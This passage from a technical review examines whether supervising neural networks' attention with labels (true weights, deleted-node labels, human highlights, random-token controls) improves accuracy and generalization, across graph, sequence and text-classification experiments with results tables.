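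| TRIANGLES, large graphs (GIN) | 22 | 20 | 22 | 85 |
| TRIANGLES, large graphs (ChebyGIN) | 30 | 26 | 48 | 99 |
| Clean digits (ChebyNet) | 97.4 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| Noisy digits (ChebyNet) | 80 | 80 | 92 | 95 |

On COLORS, attention trained on the answers alone did worse than no attention, while supervised attention raised accuracy by more than 60 points. Accuracy varied widely across the supervised runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points. On small graphs with familiar colours, the same three networks scored 96%, 94% and 100%, so most of the difference would not have shown up in a test on data like the training data.

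On TRIANGLES, supervision helped ChebyGIN but had no effect on GIN. Supervised ChebyGIN's attention reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.76 for GIN. GIN probably cannot use sums over direct neighbours to identify which nodes belong to triangles, and an attention loss cannot teach a network weights that its layers cannot compute.

On clean digits, supervision lowered accuracy by two points compared with global pooling. Even the true weights scored slightly below global pooling, so the label itself seems to discard something useful, probably the blank space around the digit. On noisy digits, where the blank patches fill with noise, supervision raised accuracy by twelve points. Knyazev and colleagues got much of this gain without labels by adding a layer to the attention module. Accuracy on noisy digits then averaged 88%, though with a spread of 10 points between runs.

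### When attention is almost right

In 100 runs of COLORS from random starting points, accuracy rose exponentially with the AUC of the attention weights. Accuracy came close to 100% only when the attention was nearly perfect, and was much lower even at an AUC of 0.99.

For example, suppose a graph has 200 nodes and ten are green, which gives 1,900 pairs of one green and one non-green node. An AUC of 0.99 means that 19 of these pairs are in the wrong order. All 19 could involve a single green node that ranks below 19 non-green nodes. A threshold that excludes this green node gives a count of 9, while one that includes it also lets through the 19 non-green nodes, which the later layers must learn to ignore.

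A network can also fail because it uses a good ranking badly. Knyazev and colleagues compared their threshold with top-k pooling, an existing method that keeps a fixed proportion of the nodes. Supervised GIN with top-k pooling reached an AUC of 0.999 but an accuracy of only 28% on large graphs with unseen colours. No single proportion suits every graph, because the number of green nodes is not proportional to the graph's size.

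The researchers could only partly confirm the sharp fall on TRIANGLES, because none of their trained attention modules became accurate enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Counting is also unusually demanding, since one missing node makes the answer wrong.

### Why bad attention reinforces itself

The attention module for COLORS is a single vector p with one entry per colour channel, and a node's score is the dot product of p with its colour. The ideal p points in the direction (0, 1, 0), which gives a high score only to green nodes. Without labels, networks whose p started close to this direction succeeded, while the others got stuck attending to the wrong nodes. Knyazev and colleagues trained some of the stuck networks for longer, but none recovered.

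A start counts as good if the cosine of the angle between p and the ideal direction is above 0.5. A random direction has a 25% chance of meeting this condition in three dimensions but only about a 2% chance in sixteen, so good starts become rare as the input to the attention module gains dimensions. With supervision, the networks reached perfect accuracy from both good and bad starts, and the starting point affected only how quickly they reached it.

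Knyazev and colleagues use a gradient to explain the trap. The attention layer outputs αᵢXᵢ for node i, where the vector Xᵢ depends on the network's parameters w. For a given α, the derivative with respect to w is αᵢ ∂Xᵢ/∂w, so each node influences the update in proportion to its current weight. If a red node has a weight of 0.9 and a green node 0.02, the red node has 45 times the influence, other things being equal. The network then gets better at using red nodes, which makes attending to them appear more useful.

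The scores have a similar problem. If c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ is the weighted average and g is the gradient of the task loss with respect to c, then

∂L_task/∂sⱼ = αⱼ g · (hⱼ − c)

The factor αⱼ makes the task-loss gradient small for a neglected unit. The vector hⱼ may also carry little useful information yet, because the network has hardly trained on it. Cross-entropy and KL divergence on the attention weights have the gradient αⱼ − qⱼ. For a relevant unit with almost no attention, this is close to −qⱼ however poor the rest of the network is, so labels can correct the attention even when training on the task loss alone has stalled.

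Training can still get stuck when attention starts out uniform. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer that averages its outputs over all positions, that a loss on the answer gives no initial gradient towards some attention patterns. Suppose every position should attend to its left-hand neighbour. A small step towards that pattern gives each input more weight in one position's output and slightly less in all the others. Apart from the ends of the sequence, these changes cancel in the average, so the classifier receives the same average as before. The changes can affect a loss on reconstructing the input at each position, because that loss scores the positions separately.

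### Labels from deleting nodes

Real graphs rarely come with true attention weights, so Knyazev and colleagues also tested what they call weak supervision, which uses the labels described earlier. They built these labels by deleting each node in turn from the input to a network without attention, which takes N + 1 predictions for a graph with N nodes.

On COLORS, ChebyNet with weak labels scored 73% on large graphs with unseen colours, compared with 75% with oracle labels and 15% with global pooling. On noisy digits, weak labels gave 89%, compared with 92% with the true shares. The researchers also used some of their own knowledge in the digits task, by setting the label to zero for patches below a certain brightness.

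Weak labels improved accuracy only slightly on large triangle graphs. ChebyGIN scored 30% with them, compared with 26% for attention without labels and 30% for global pooling, although the AUC of its attention reached 0.88. The network that supplied the labels counted triangles correctly in only 66% of the small graphs, so the change in its output when a node was deleted did not reliably show whether that node was part of a triangle.

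The researchers also tried weak labels on three sets of real graphs, one of scientific collaborations and two of proteins, training on smaller graphs and testing mostly on larger ones. Weak labels raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points over unsupervised attention. The largest gain was on D&D, a protein set, after training on graphs with up to 200 nodes and testing on graphs with up to 5,748. Accuracy was 29.7% with global pooling, 51.9% with unsupervised attention and 54.3% with weak labels. Most of the improvement over global pooling therefore came from adding attention, and the 2.4 points from the labels were smaller than the five-point spread between runs.

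### Lookup tables and symbol rewriting

Labels in the graph tasks mark which units matter, and labels for sequences can also mark when each unit matters. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such labels help a network combine familiar steps in new ways. It used recurrent networks that compute new attention weights for each output symbol, as in translation.

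Their first task uses eight lookup tables, each a random one-to-one mapping between strings of three bits. The input "001 t2 t1" means the network should look up 001 in table t2, then look up the result in t1. If t2 maps 001 to 000 and t1 maps 000 to 011, the correct output is "001 000 011", the input string followed by both results. Memorising eight small tables is easy, so the hard part is learning that any table can follow any other.

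At each output step, the attention target is one-hot, with all the weight on one input symbol. The network should attend to "001" for the first output, "t2" for the second and "t1" for the third. The attention loss is cross-entropy, averaged over the output steps.

There are 64 possible pairs of tables, and Hupkes and colleagues held back data in three ways:

- Held-out inputs: for each pair, two of the eight possible bit strings do not appear in training.
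- Held-out compositions: eight pairs do not appear in training at all.
- Held-out tables: t7 and t8 appear in training only on their own, never in a pair.

The unguided networks were almost perfect on the training data, but none averaged more than 30% on the held-out data, whatever their size or attention mechanism. The best guided configuration was close to perfect on held-out inputs and held-out compositions. Its accuracy was slightly lower on held-out tables, the hardest test, where some of the eight runs fell short of a perfect score. Guidance also prevented overfitting. Test loss rose during training in the unguided networks but only fell in the guided ones.

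The second task is symbol rewriting. There are 40 possible input symbols, and the network replaces each one with three output symbols from that symbol's own alphabet. Each of the three can take 16 forms. For all three, the target puts all the attention on the input symbol they replace. Training inputs contain 5 to 10 different symbols, and the tests include shorter inputs, longer ones and inputs with repeated symbols. Over 50 runs, guided networks were more accurate on every test, varied less and trained faster, but they did not fully solve the task. The validation data used to decide when to stop training included examples of every test condition, so these tests are a little easier than they appear.

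Since one-hot targets also make attention sharper, Hupkes and colleagues checked whether sharpness alone could explain the gains. They used Gumbel softmax to force sharp attention in an unguided network and saw no similar improvement, so the gains depended on training the network where to attend.

### Inserting the correct weights

Low accuracy after supervision could mean that attending to the labelled units does not help, or that the network has not learned to attend to them on new inputs. Hupkes and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with a test they call oracle guidance. During the forward pass, they replaced the network's attention weights with the target weights and ran the rest of the network as usual.

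On lookup sequences longer than those in training, the attention of guided networks became diffuse and their accuracy fell rapidly. When Hupkes and colleagues inserted the correct attention weights, accuracy was perfect almost every time on both tasks, even for very long lookup sequences. The correct weights were therefore useful at every length tested, but the networks had not learned to produce them beyond the training lengths. They suggest that separate networks for attention and output might work better.

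On large triangle graphs, giving ChebyGIN the true attention weights raised its accuracy by 69 points over global pooling, while supervising its attention raised it by only 18. On noisy digits, the true weights added 15 points and supervision added 12. In the text-to-SQL parser of Shi and colleagues, described earlier, supervision produced only a small part of the gain from inserting annotated alignments, as it did on the triangle graphs.

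However, inserted weights can overstate the value of good attention because they may contain the answer. In COLORS, the network has to count the green nodes, and the weight on each green node is 1 divided by that count. The lookup-table weights reveal only the order of the steps, so Hupkes and colleagues' result does not have this problem.

Similar interventions have since shown that attention is often the slow part of training a transformer. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. The loss plateaued for many steps and then dropped suddenly. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made the network converge faster, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 delayed convergence. The plateau disappeared when they reused a trained network's embeddings and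 attention parameters and retrained only the later layers. Reusing the trained feed-forward layers, or the trained embeddings without the attention parameters, did not remove it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with 16 input bits and 16 output bits, where each output bit is 1 if an odd number of its three assigned input bits are 1. In ordinary training, performance improves in sudden jumps, and the jump the researchers examined came when two attention heads found the three inputs for one output bit. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores of the correct inputs before the softmax, the transformer learned the task almost immediately. In both studies, the correct pattern was built into the network's computation, so they show how much the right attention helps but not whether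 an attention loss could teach it.

### Why attention spreads on longer inputs

Softmax accounts for some of the spreading. Suppose a network trained on five units gives the correct one a weight of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other four. The correct unit's exponentiated score is then 396 times that of any other unit. If this ratio holds as the input grows to n units, the weight on the correct unit is 396/(396 + n − 1), which falls to 0.89 for 50 units and 0.44 for 500. The attention loss was almost zero at the training length, so training did little to increase the ratio further.

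Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that no unit's attention weight can exceed exp(δ)/n, where n is the number of units and δ is the gap between the highest and lowest score. If δ has a fixed limit, every weight must shrink toward zero as n grows. They also prove that such a limit exists for any standard transformer with a finite vocabulary. They then trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384.

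The gap varies widely between heads. In Google's language model Gemma 2B, Veličković and colleagues measured gaps between 2.3 and 14.8 on a text of about 4,000 tokens, with an average of 5.7. A head with the average gap can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one of 4,000 tokens, while a head with the largest gap can give more than 99% to a single token.

This limit probably explains only part of what Hupkes and colleagues saw. If a network gives one of three symbols a weight of 0.99, the same scores would still give that symbol about 0.96 among ten. Attention became diffuse after a few extra tables, so the scores must also have got worse on the longer inputs.

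The structure of the task also affects how well attention focuses. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, analyse a one-layer transformer that learns to track a state through a series of actions, with exact labels for every intermediate state. In some tasks, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, as with rotations of a dial. They prove that attention then concentrates sharply on the relevant steps and that the network can handle much longer series than it trained on. If the actions are permutations, many different actions can take one state to another. This creates distractors that dilute attention, and the network can handle only a constant multiple of the training length.

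*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) finds that language models can fail to find the right document in very large collections because their attention spreads out. One remedy it considers is to change the softmax by multiplying every score by s · log n, where s is a constant. The ratio exp(δ) then becomes n^(sδ), which grows faster than n when sδ is above 1, so the correct unit can keep its share of attention.

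Another remedy replaces softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025), a model using such a function reversed sequences four times the training length with 96.4% accuracy, while one using softmax scored 0%. Every method tested failed to sort sequences longer than four times the training length.

### Exact labels in transformers

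Direct attention supervision with exact labels is rare in transformers. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale*, a thesis from 2025, describes AttentionTuner, which trains an agent to imitate an expert's actions in games that require memory. A second loss trains a single attention head to attend to the earlier observations that each action depends on. In the game Mortar Mayhem, the head learned the correct links between actions and observations, while a transformer trained without this loss learned only some of them, in a different layer. This evidence comes from attention maps, which show that attention moved to the labelled observations but not how much the agent relied on them.

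More often, researchers supervise an intermediate result and leave the network to learn the attention pattern that produces it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training, it got about 1% of products right, and so did a 12-layer version. The middle digits of the product are hardest because each depends on many pairs of digits and on a carry.

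The label that solved the problem is a running value for each output digit, equal to the sum of the relevant pairwise products plus the carry. For 12 × 34, the units value is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens value is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds value is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. Bai and colleagues added a squared-error loss that trained two second-layer heads to predict this value at each output digit, and accuracy rose to 99%. The attention pattern also changed, though no label described it. First-layer heads attended to the pairs of digits to be multiplied, and one second-layer head attended to all the digits that the current output depends on.

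The same approach helped much less in *ORION* (2026). Gokul and Meher trained transformers to follow a sheet of paper through a series of folds (Folding) or a grid through shifts of its rows and columns (GridShift). Extra outputs had to predict the exact state after every step. They varied the labels and the position encoding separately, comparing absolute positions with rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on programs of five to eight steps, after training on programs of one to four steps.

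| Position encoding | State labels | Folding | GridShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Absolute | Yes | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Rotary | No | 65.1 | 57.5 |
| Rotary | Yes | 66.7 | 59.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement on longer programs came from the rotary embeddings, although the abstract attributes it to the state labels. The labels added about two points with rotary embeddings and had no reliable effect without them. They helped more in the largest network, where accuracy on Folding rose from 54.6% to 62.8% and improved in all five runs.

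Gokul and Meher also trained networks on random, shuffled or otherwise corrupted labels. On the hardest GridShift test, these networks scored 3% to 5%, while those trained on correct labels scored 22.5%. But the network with rotary embeddings and no labels scored 22.4% on the same test, so the comparison does not show that correct labels improved accuracy. With absolute positions, the labels made the network's internal states change more smoothly from step to step but did not improve accuracy on longer programs.

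Networks can also learn a shortcut to the answer instead of the steps given by exact labels. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, studied a standard graph network that learns to sort 16 numbers, with labels for every step of insertion sort. Over 1,000 training steps, the loss on the final answer fell quickly while the loss on the intermediate steps barely moved. They then decoded an answer from the network's internal vectors at each sorting step. For 32 of 64 lists, the vectors already gave the sorted order at step 4, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps.

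They then built a network that must convert its internal vectors to one of a few predefined states after every step, which makes such shortcuts much harder. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it correctly sorted every test list of up to 128. This required one more label, marking whether the current number has reached its place. Without that label, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although its attention could reach all the information needed to work this out. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), which inspired the design, reports perfect scores on several graph algorithms using step labels, discrete states and hard attention.

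A network can follow the labelled steps without its answer depending on them. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) found that a network trained with step labels reproduced the algorithm's steps but did not capture exactly how they determine the result. Networks trained without step labels tended to process more of the input in parallel, so step labels may also impose a procedure that suits the network poorly.

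### From exact tasks to natural data

Baherwani and colleagues point out that natural language has no single correct attention pattern. A researcher cannot insert the true weights for a film review, so it's harder to tell whether a poor result comes from a flawed target or from the network's failure to learn it.

The counting tasks also make unlabelled units irrelevant by design, whereas in ordinary data these units often carry information, as the blank patches around a digit do. Human labels are much less accurate than the attention that COLORS requires, but they may still be useful because ordinary tasks are probably less sensitive to errors. A film review, for example, usually contains several phrases that support the same verdict.

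Knyazev and colleagues' networks delete low-scoring nodes, so later layers cannot use them. A typical text classifier deletes nothing, so the same improvement in attention may change its answer less. Most of these experiments also used small, randomly initialized networks, where labels can correct poor initial attention. This correction is less necessary in a pretrained language model, whose initial attention patterns already work for many tasks.

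Finally, the tests change the size or noise of the input but keep the rule the same, so each green node still adds one to the count. In natural data, however, the labelled units can themselves contain a spurious correlation. If annotators highlight "another dull Smith film" in negative reviews, a network can attend to exactly those words and still base its answer on the director's name.

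## Text with human highlights: does accuracy rise, and because of the labels?

For ordinary text, where the right attention is unknown, researchers can test whether the human highlights matter by training the same network on deliberately wrong labels, such as randomly chosen words. If accuracy rises as much with the wrong labels as with the human highlights, the gain does not come from what the annotators marked. Two studies made this comparison and got different results, probably because one trained on half a million examples and the other often on a few hundred.

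### Highlights in natural language inference

In natural language inference, a network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Networks often learn to predict the answer from the hypothesis alone, using a spurious correlation that holds in SNLI, a standard dataset with about 550,000 training pairs, but not in general.

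*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) uses a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the important words and wrote a short explanation. In one example, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" count as relevant.

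The researchers built one attention target from the highlights and another from the explanation, giving equal weight to each relevant word, and averaged the two. They added the squared error between this target and the attention of BERT's classification token in the final layer to the training loss, with λ = 1. To choose among the layer's 12 heads, they supervised each head alone and ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy. Supervising the best three worked better than supervising all 12, perhaps because the other heads serve different functions.

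The table gives accuracy in percent. The first two columns of results are averages over 25 runs. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a network reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. MNLI covers other kinds of text, HANS contains pairs on which simple rules about syntax fail, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models.

| Test | No supervision | Human labels | Shuffled labels |
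|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MNLI (average of two sets) | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | – |
| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | – |

Human labels raised accuracy by 0.4 points on SNLI and by more on most out-of-distribution tests. Earlier attempts to train on these explanations had mostly failed to improve accuracy on either kind of test, so the result raised expectations for attention supervision. DeBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, gained less, with SNLI accuracy rising only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

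When all 12 heads were supervised, the share of attention on the premise and the separator after it rose from 23% to 51%. In the layer below, which the attention loss did not target, it rose from 31% to 54%. The share on punctuation fell from 14% to 1%. This shift towards the premise fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard, where the hypothesis alone is misleading.

Stacey and colleagues made the shuffled labels by randomly rearranging the target shares among the words within the premise and within the hypothesis. Each sentence kept its total share, so these labels also encouraged the network to attend to the premise. Even so, accuracy fell below that of the unsupervised network, so attending to the premise is not enough and the choice of words matters. This is good evidence that the labels caused the gain, but the gain is less than one point on most tests and required explanations for the whole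 training set.

### Larger gains on new datasets

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, looked for benefits that don't show up on ordinary test sets. They trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on short film reviews from the SST dataset and tested it on other kinds of review. They combined three ways of scoring words, including final-layer attention, with six losses, and none of the 18 combinations significantly improved accuracy on SST itself.

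The differences were larger on the other datasets. When the researchers supervised attention with mean absolute error, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | No supervision | Supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 93.9 ± 0.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.2 ± 0.6 |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.2 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 96.2 ± 2.0 |

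These figures are averages of three runs. On long film reviews, the 6.3-point gain is slightly smaller than the spread between unsupervised runs, so its true size is uncertain. The supervised runs varied less on all three new datasets, which suggests that part of the benefit came from avoiding occasional bad runs.

A further result from Joshi and colleagues raises doubts about how much the annotators' judgement contributed. They replaced the highlights with automatic labels that mark every word found in a sentiment dictionary. Supervised attention then scored 94.7% on Yelp, almost the same as with human highlights, and 94.3% on long film reviews. On film reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning, the dictionary labels scored 91.9%, against 89.4% for human highlights. The network could therefore get much of the benefit without anyone highlighting individual reviews. The dictionary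 labels did less well on tests of specific skills, such as handling negation and typing errors.

Second, more highlights did not reliably raise accuracy. In an experiment that supervised gradient-based scores, researchers varied how many training reviews had highlights, choosing those on which the network's word scores were least concentrated. Accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5% with highlights for 5% of the training data, 95.3% with 15%, 93.5% with 50% and 95.5% with all of it. If the network were mainly learning which words matter, accuracy should rise with the number of highlights.

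### Random tokens as a control

Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this suspicion. For each training text, they counted the highlighted tokens and randomly chose the same number of tokens, using unhighlighted ones wherever possible. Their control therefore trains attention away from the words annotators considered important. They describe such a baseline as unexplored, although the shuffled labels of Stacey and colleagues are similar.

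They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa on four datasets: long film reviews from IMDb, short reviews from SST, hate speech, and statements of opinion on public issues. They supervised the classification token's final-layer attention, averaged over heads, with each of five losses: KL divergence, absolute error, squared error, the linear mass loss, and the order loss. They also varied the amount of training data, starting from 100 examples.

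The table shows BERT's F1 on the long film reviews. The supervised rows are averages over the five losses, and each underlying score is an average of three runs.

| Attention labels | 100 reviews | 200 reviews | 500 reviews | 1,472 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Human highlights | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Random tokens | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, supervision raised F1 by 0.13 to 0.18, and using random tokens in place of human highlights still produced most of that increase. Highlights scored about 0.02 higher than random tokens at these sizes. The difference was larger with 100 reviews, where random tokens did not help on average. With the full dataset, neither kind of label made much difference.

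Results for individual losses varied more than these averages. With 200 reviews, KL divergence gave 0.75 with highlights and 0.74 with random tokens. With 100 reviews, squared error gave 0.71 with highlights and 0.41 with random tokens. With 500 reviews, absolute error did better with random tokens (0.92) than with highlights (0.81).

The pattern was similar on SST. With 200 examples, BERT scored 0.37 without attention supervision and between 0.84 and 0.89 with four of the five losses, whether the labels were human highlights or random tokens. With the fifth loss, KL divergence, it scored 0.46 with highlights and 0.47 with random tokens. The search for training settings had selected a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ for KL divergence, which is probably too low for the network to learn much. Some of the apparent gains and failures on small datasets may therefore come from this search, which tried only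 20 combinations of learning rate and λ per condition.

The other two datasets provide less evidence. The opinion dataset has only 21 test texts, and the paper reports identical in-domain BERT scores for hate speech and SST, evidently by mistake.

Supervision with random tokens also produced gains on new kinds of text. After training on 500 film reviews, BERT scored 0.53 on Yelp reviews without attention supervision, 0.80 with KL divergence on highlights and 0.78 with KL divergence on random tokens. After training on all 1,472 reviews, the three scores were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80. Better results on unfamiliar data therefore don't by themselves show that a network has learned from the highlights.

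DeBERTa had less to gain, since it already scored 0.91 after training on 100 film reviews without supervision. With the full set of film reviews, supervision made it worse on unfamiliar text and, as with the gains, it mattered little which tokens the labels marked. Its F1 on product reviews was 0.64 without supervision, 0.35 to 0.54 with highlights and 0.35 to 0.52 with random tokens.

### Why wrong labels can help

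Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the attention loss acts as noise that prevents overfitting, so they shuffled the answers in the training data until the text no longer predicted them. A network could then reduce its task loss only by memorising individual examples. Unsupervised BERT began memorising after about 100 training steps, and unsupervised DeBERTa after about 70. Networks with an attention loss did not, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the labels were highlights or random tokens.

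This supports the noise explanation but does not fully establish it, because a second loss with a large coefficient could also slow memorisation by competing with the task loss. Under either explanation, the effect does not depend on marking the right words. Training attention to spread evenly over the text gave results similar to no supervision, so flatter attention alone does not seem to explain the gains.

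The theory of Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, helps to explain why supervision should matter most when data are scarce. It treats training as a search through a set H of possible classifiers. For a classifier h chosen by its performance on n labelled examples, a standard guarantee is that, with high probability,

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H) + a term proportional to 1/√n

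Here, err is the error rate on new data of the same kind, and h* is the best classifier in H. Rₙ(H), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the classifiers in H can fit random answers to n examples. A set that can fit almost any answers offers many ways to overfit.

Explanation labels narrow the search to a smaller set H_τ, which contains the classifiers whose explanations differ from the labels by at most a tolerance τ on average. Apart from a correction for checking this on a limited number of examples, the guarantee becomes

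err(h) ≤ err(h*_τ) + 2Rₙ(H_τ) + a term proportional to 1/√n

where h*_τ is the best classifier in the smaller set. The second term falls because a smaller set is less able to fit random answers. The first term can rise, because imperfect labels may exclude the best classifier.

Pukdee and colleagues calculate the reduction for linear models whose weight vector has length at most B, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Without explanations, the bound on Rₙ is B/√n. If the inputs have 100 dimensions and the explanations fix the direction of the weights to within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), their formula multiplies the bound by 0.21. With 100 examples, the bound falls by 0.08B, from 0.10B to 0.02B. With 10,000, it falls by only 0.008B, from 0.010B to 0.002B.

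The error added by imperfect labels, err(h*_τ) − err(h*), does not shrink as the number of examples n grows, so labels that help with 100 examples can do harm with 10,000. In experiments with small networks and exact gradients as labels, explanations also helped most when there were few labelled examples.

Under the theory, random tokens can help too because any extra requirement may reduce a network's ability to fit random answers, which is what the shuffled-answer experiment tested. The requirement lowers accuracy only slightly if the network can still classify well with unusual attention in its last layer. With the half a million examples of Stacey and colleagues, there is much less overfitting to prevent, so a wrong target hurts accuracy and brings almost no benefit. This would explain why the two control experiments gave different results, though nobody has tested it by varying only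 the amount of data across that range.

The calculations apply to labels for gradients, which restrict a classifier more directly than labels for attention do. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so knowing the gradient almost determines the model, whereas a transformer can match an attention target in one layer and still compute its answer in many ways. The guarantee also assumes that the test data are the same kind as the training data, so it does not cover spurious correlations that disappear in new data.

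### SHAP scores do not follow attention

If highlights taught BERT to rely on different words, another attribution method should detect the change. Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction by comparing the network's outputs when different combinations of tokens are present. They applied it to 100 test texts per dataset, or all 21 for the opinion dataset, and measured how well the scores matched the highlights.

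With all the SST training data, supervising BERT's attention with a KL divergence loss on human highlights raised the AUC of its attention against those highlights from 0.49 to 0.83. The AUC of its SHAP scores fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Across the experiments, the two AUCs did not correlate. SHAP scores agreed more with the highlights when a network was more accurate, whether or not attention supervision had caused the higher accuracy.

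The most direct reading is that supervision changed the attention weights but had little effect on what the answers depend on. However, SHAP is an estimate and could miss a subtle change. Ferreira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with several other attribution methods.

### An exception: a planted punctuation cue

Human highlights had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a strong spurious correlation. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They replaced full stops and question marks with exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks with question marks in negative ones. A network can then classify the altered reviews from their punctuation alone.

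They tested the networks on reviews with the same cue as in training, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive reviews were full of question marks. The table shows F1 after training with the cue in 75% of reviews. The attention loss is KL divergence for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa.

| Network | Attention labels | Unaltered reviews | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|
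| BERT | None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT | Human highlights | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| BERT | Random tokens | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | None | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa | Human highlights | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | Random tokens | 0.93 | 0.20 |

On unaltered reviews, highlights raised BERT's F1 by 0.27, compared with 0.07 for random tokens. Highlights also beat random tokens with three of the other four losses, and the two were almost equal with the order loss. The random selection never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of label discouraged attention to the cue. The extra benefit of highlights must therefore come from directing BERT's attention to words that carry sentiment.

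BERT still used the cue, however. Its F1 of zero on the reversed reviews means it got essentially all of them wrong, whereas guessing would give about 0.5. It had learned enough about the words to classify reviews with normal punctuation, but it followed the punctuation cue whenever it was present. Testing only on unaltered reviews would have made the correction look more complete than it was.

DeBERTa relied less heavily on the cue. Highlights raised its F1 on reversed reviews from 0.05 to 0.37, which is still worse than guessing. Its F1 also varied by 0.24 across the three runs with highlights, more than the gap between highlights and random tokens.

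The correction worked better when the cue was less common or the attention loss was stronger. With the cue in 25% of reviews, squared error on highlights raised BERT's F1 on reversed reviews from 0.07 to 0.27, compared with 0.09 for random tokens. With the cue in 50% of reviews, a larger λ improved performance on reversed reviews when the labels were human highlights. A team that chooses λ by accuracy on data with the same cue could easily miss this improvement, because nearly every network scores close to 1.00 on that data.

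SHAP scores did not reflect these improvements either, even though the predictions had clearly changed. An unchanged SHAP score is therefore weaker evidence that supervision had no effect, which makes tests with altered inputs especially useful.

### What highlights leave out

Because highlights are often incomplete, an attention loss can penalise a network for attending to unmarked words that are equally good evidence. Disagreement between annotators can also make highlights too broad. The hate-speech dataset has three annotators per post, and Herrewijnen and colleagues combined all their marks, so the highlights cover 43% of the average text. When nearly half of a short text is highlighted, a network can learn little from attention supervision.

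*Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much useful evidence can lie outside the highlights. The task is to identify where in the body a cancer began, out of 69 possible sites. The study used 128,649 pathology reports and 99,125 rationales, which are passages that specialists highlighted to justify their choice of site. A rationale averages about 14 words and covers about 4% of its report.

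Metzner and colleagues trained one version of a medical transformer on whole reports, one on rationales alone and one on reports with the rationales deleted. On whole test reports, their accuracies were 88.5%, 80.1% and 88.1%, respectively. Removing the passages that specialists considered decisive from the training reports lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The rest of a report evidently contains enough information to identify most sites, though some of that information may be only spuriously correlated with the site.

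The low score for rationales alone is harder to interpret, because that network was trained on short extracts but tested on long reports. Rationales mattered somewhat more for rare cancers. Deleting them lowered macro F1, which weights rare and common cancer sites equally, from 0.567 to 0.553.

### Highlights or more labelled texts?

Instead of highlighting rationales, annotators could spend the same effort labelling more texts. Metzner and colleagues compared these options by adding either 96,679 rationales or 96,679 further reports to a starting set of 87,252 labelled reports. They used each rationale as a separate short training text, with the same answer as its source report, rather than to supervise attention. In preliminary trials, this had given higher accuracy than using the rationales as word-level labels or attention masks.

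The table shows results for the standard transformer and for a version with an extra attention mechanism for phrases.

| Training data | Standard: accuracy | Standard: macro F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 88.5 | 0.567 | 90.0 | 0.597 |
| With rationales | 88.8 | 0.571 | 90.4 | 0.617 |
| With more reports | 90.3 | 0.611 | 90.8 | 0.625 |

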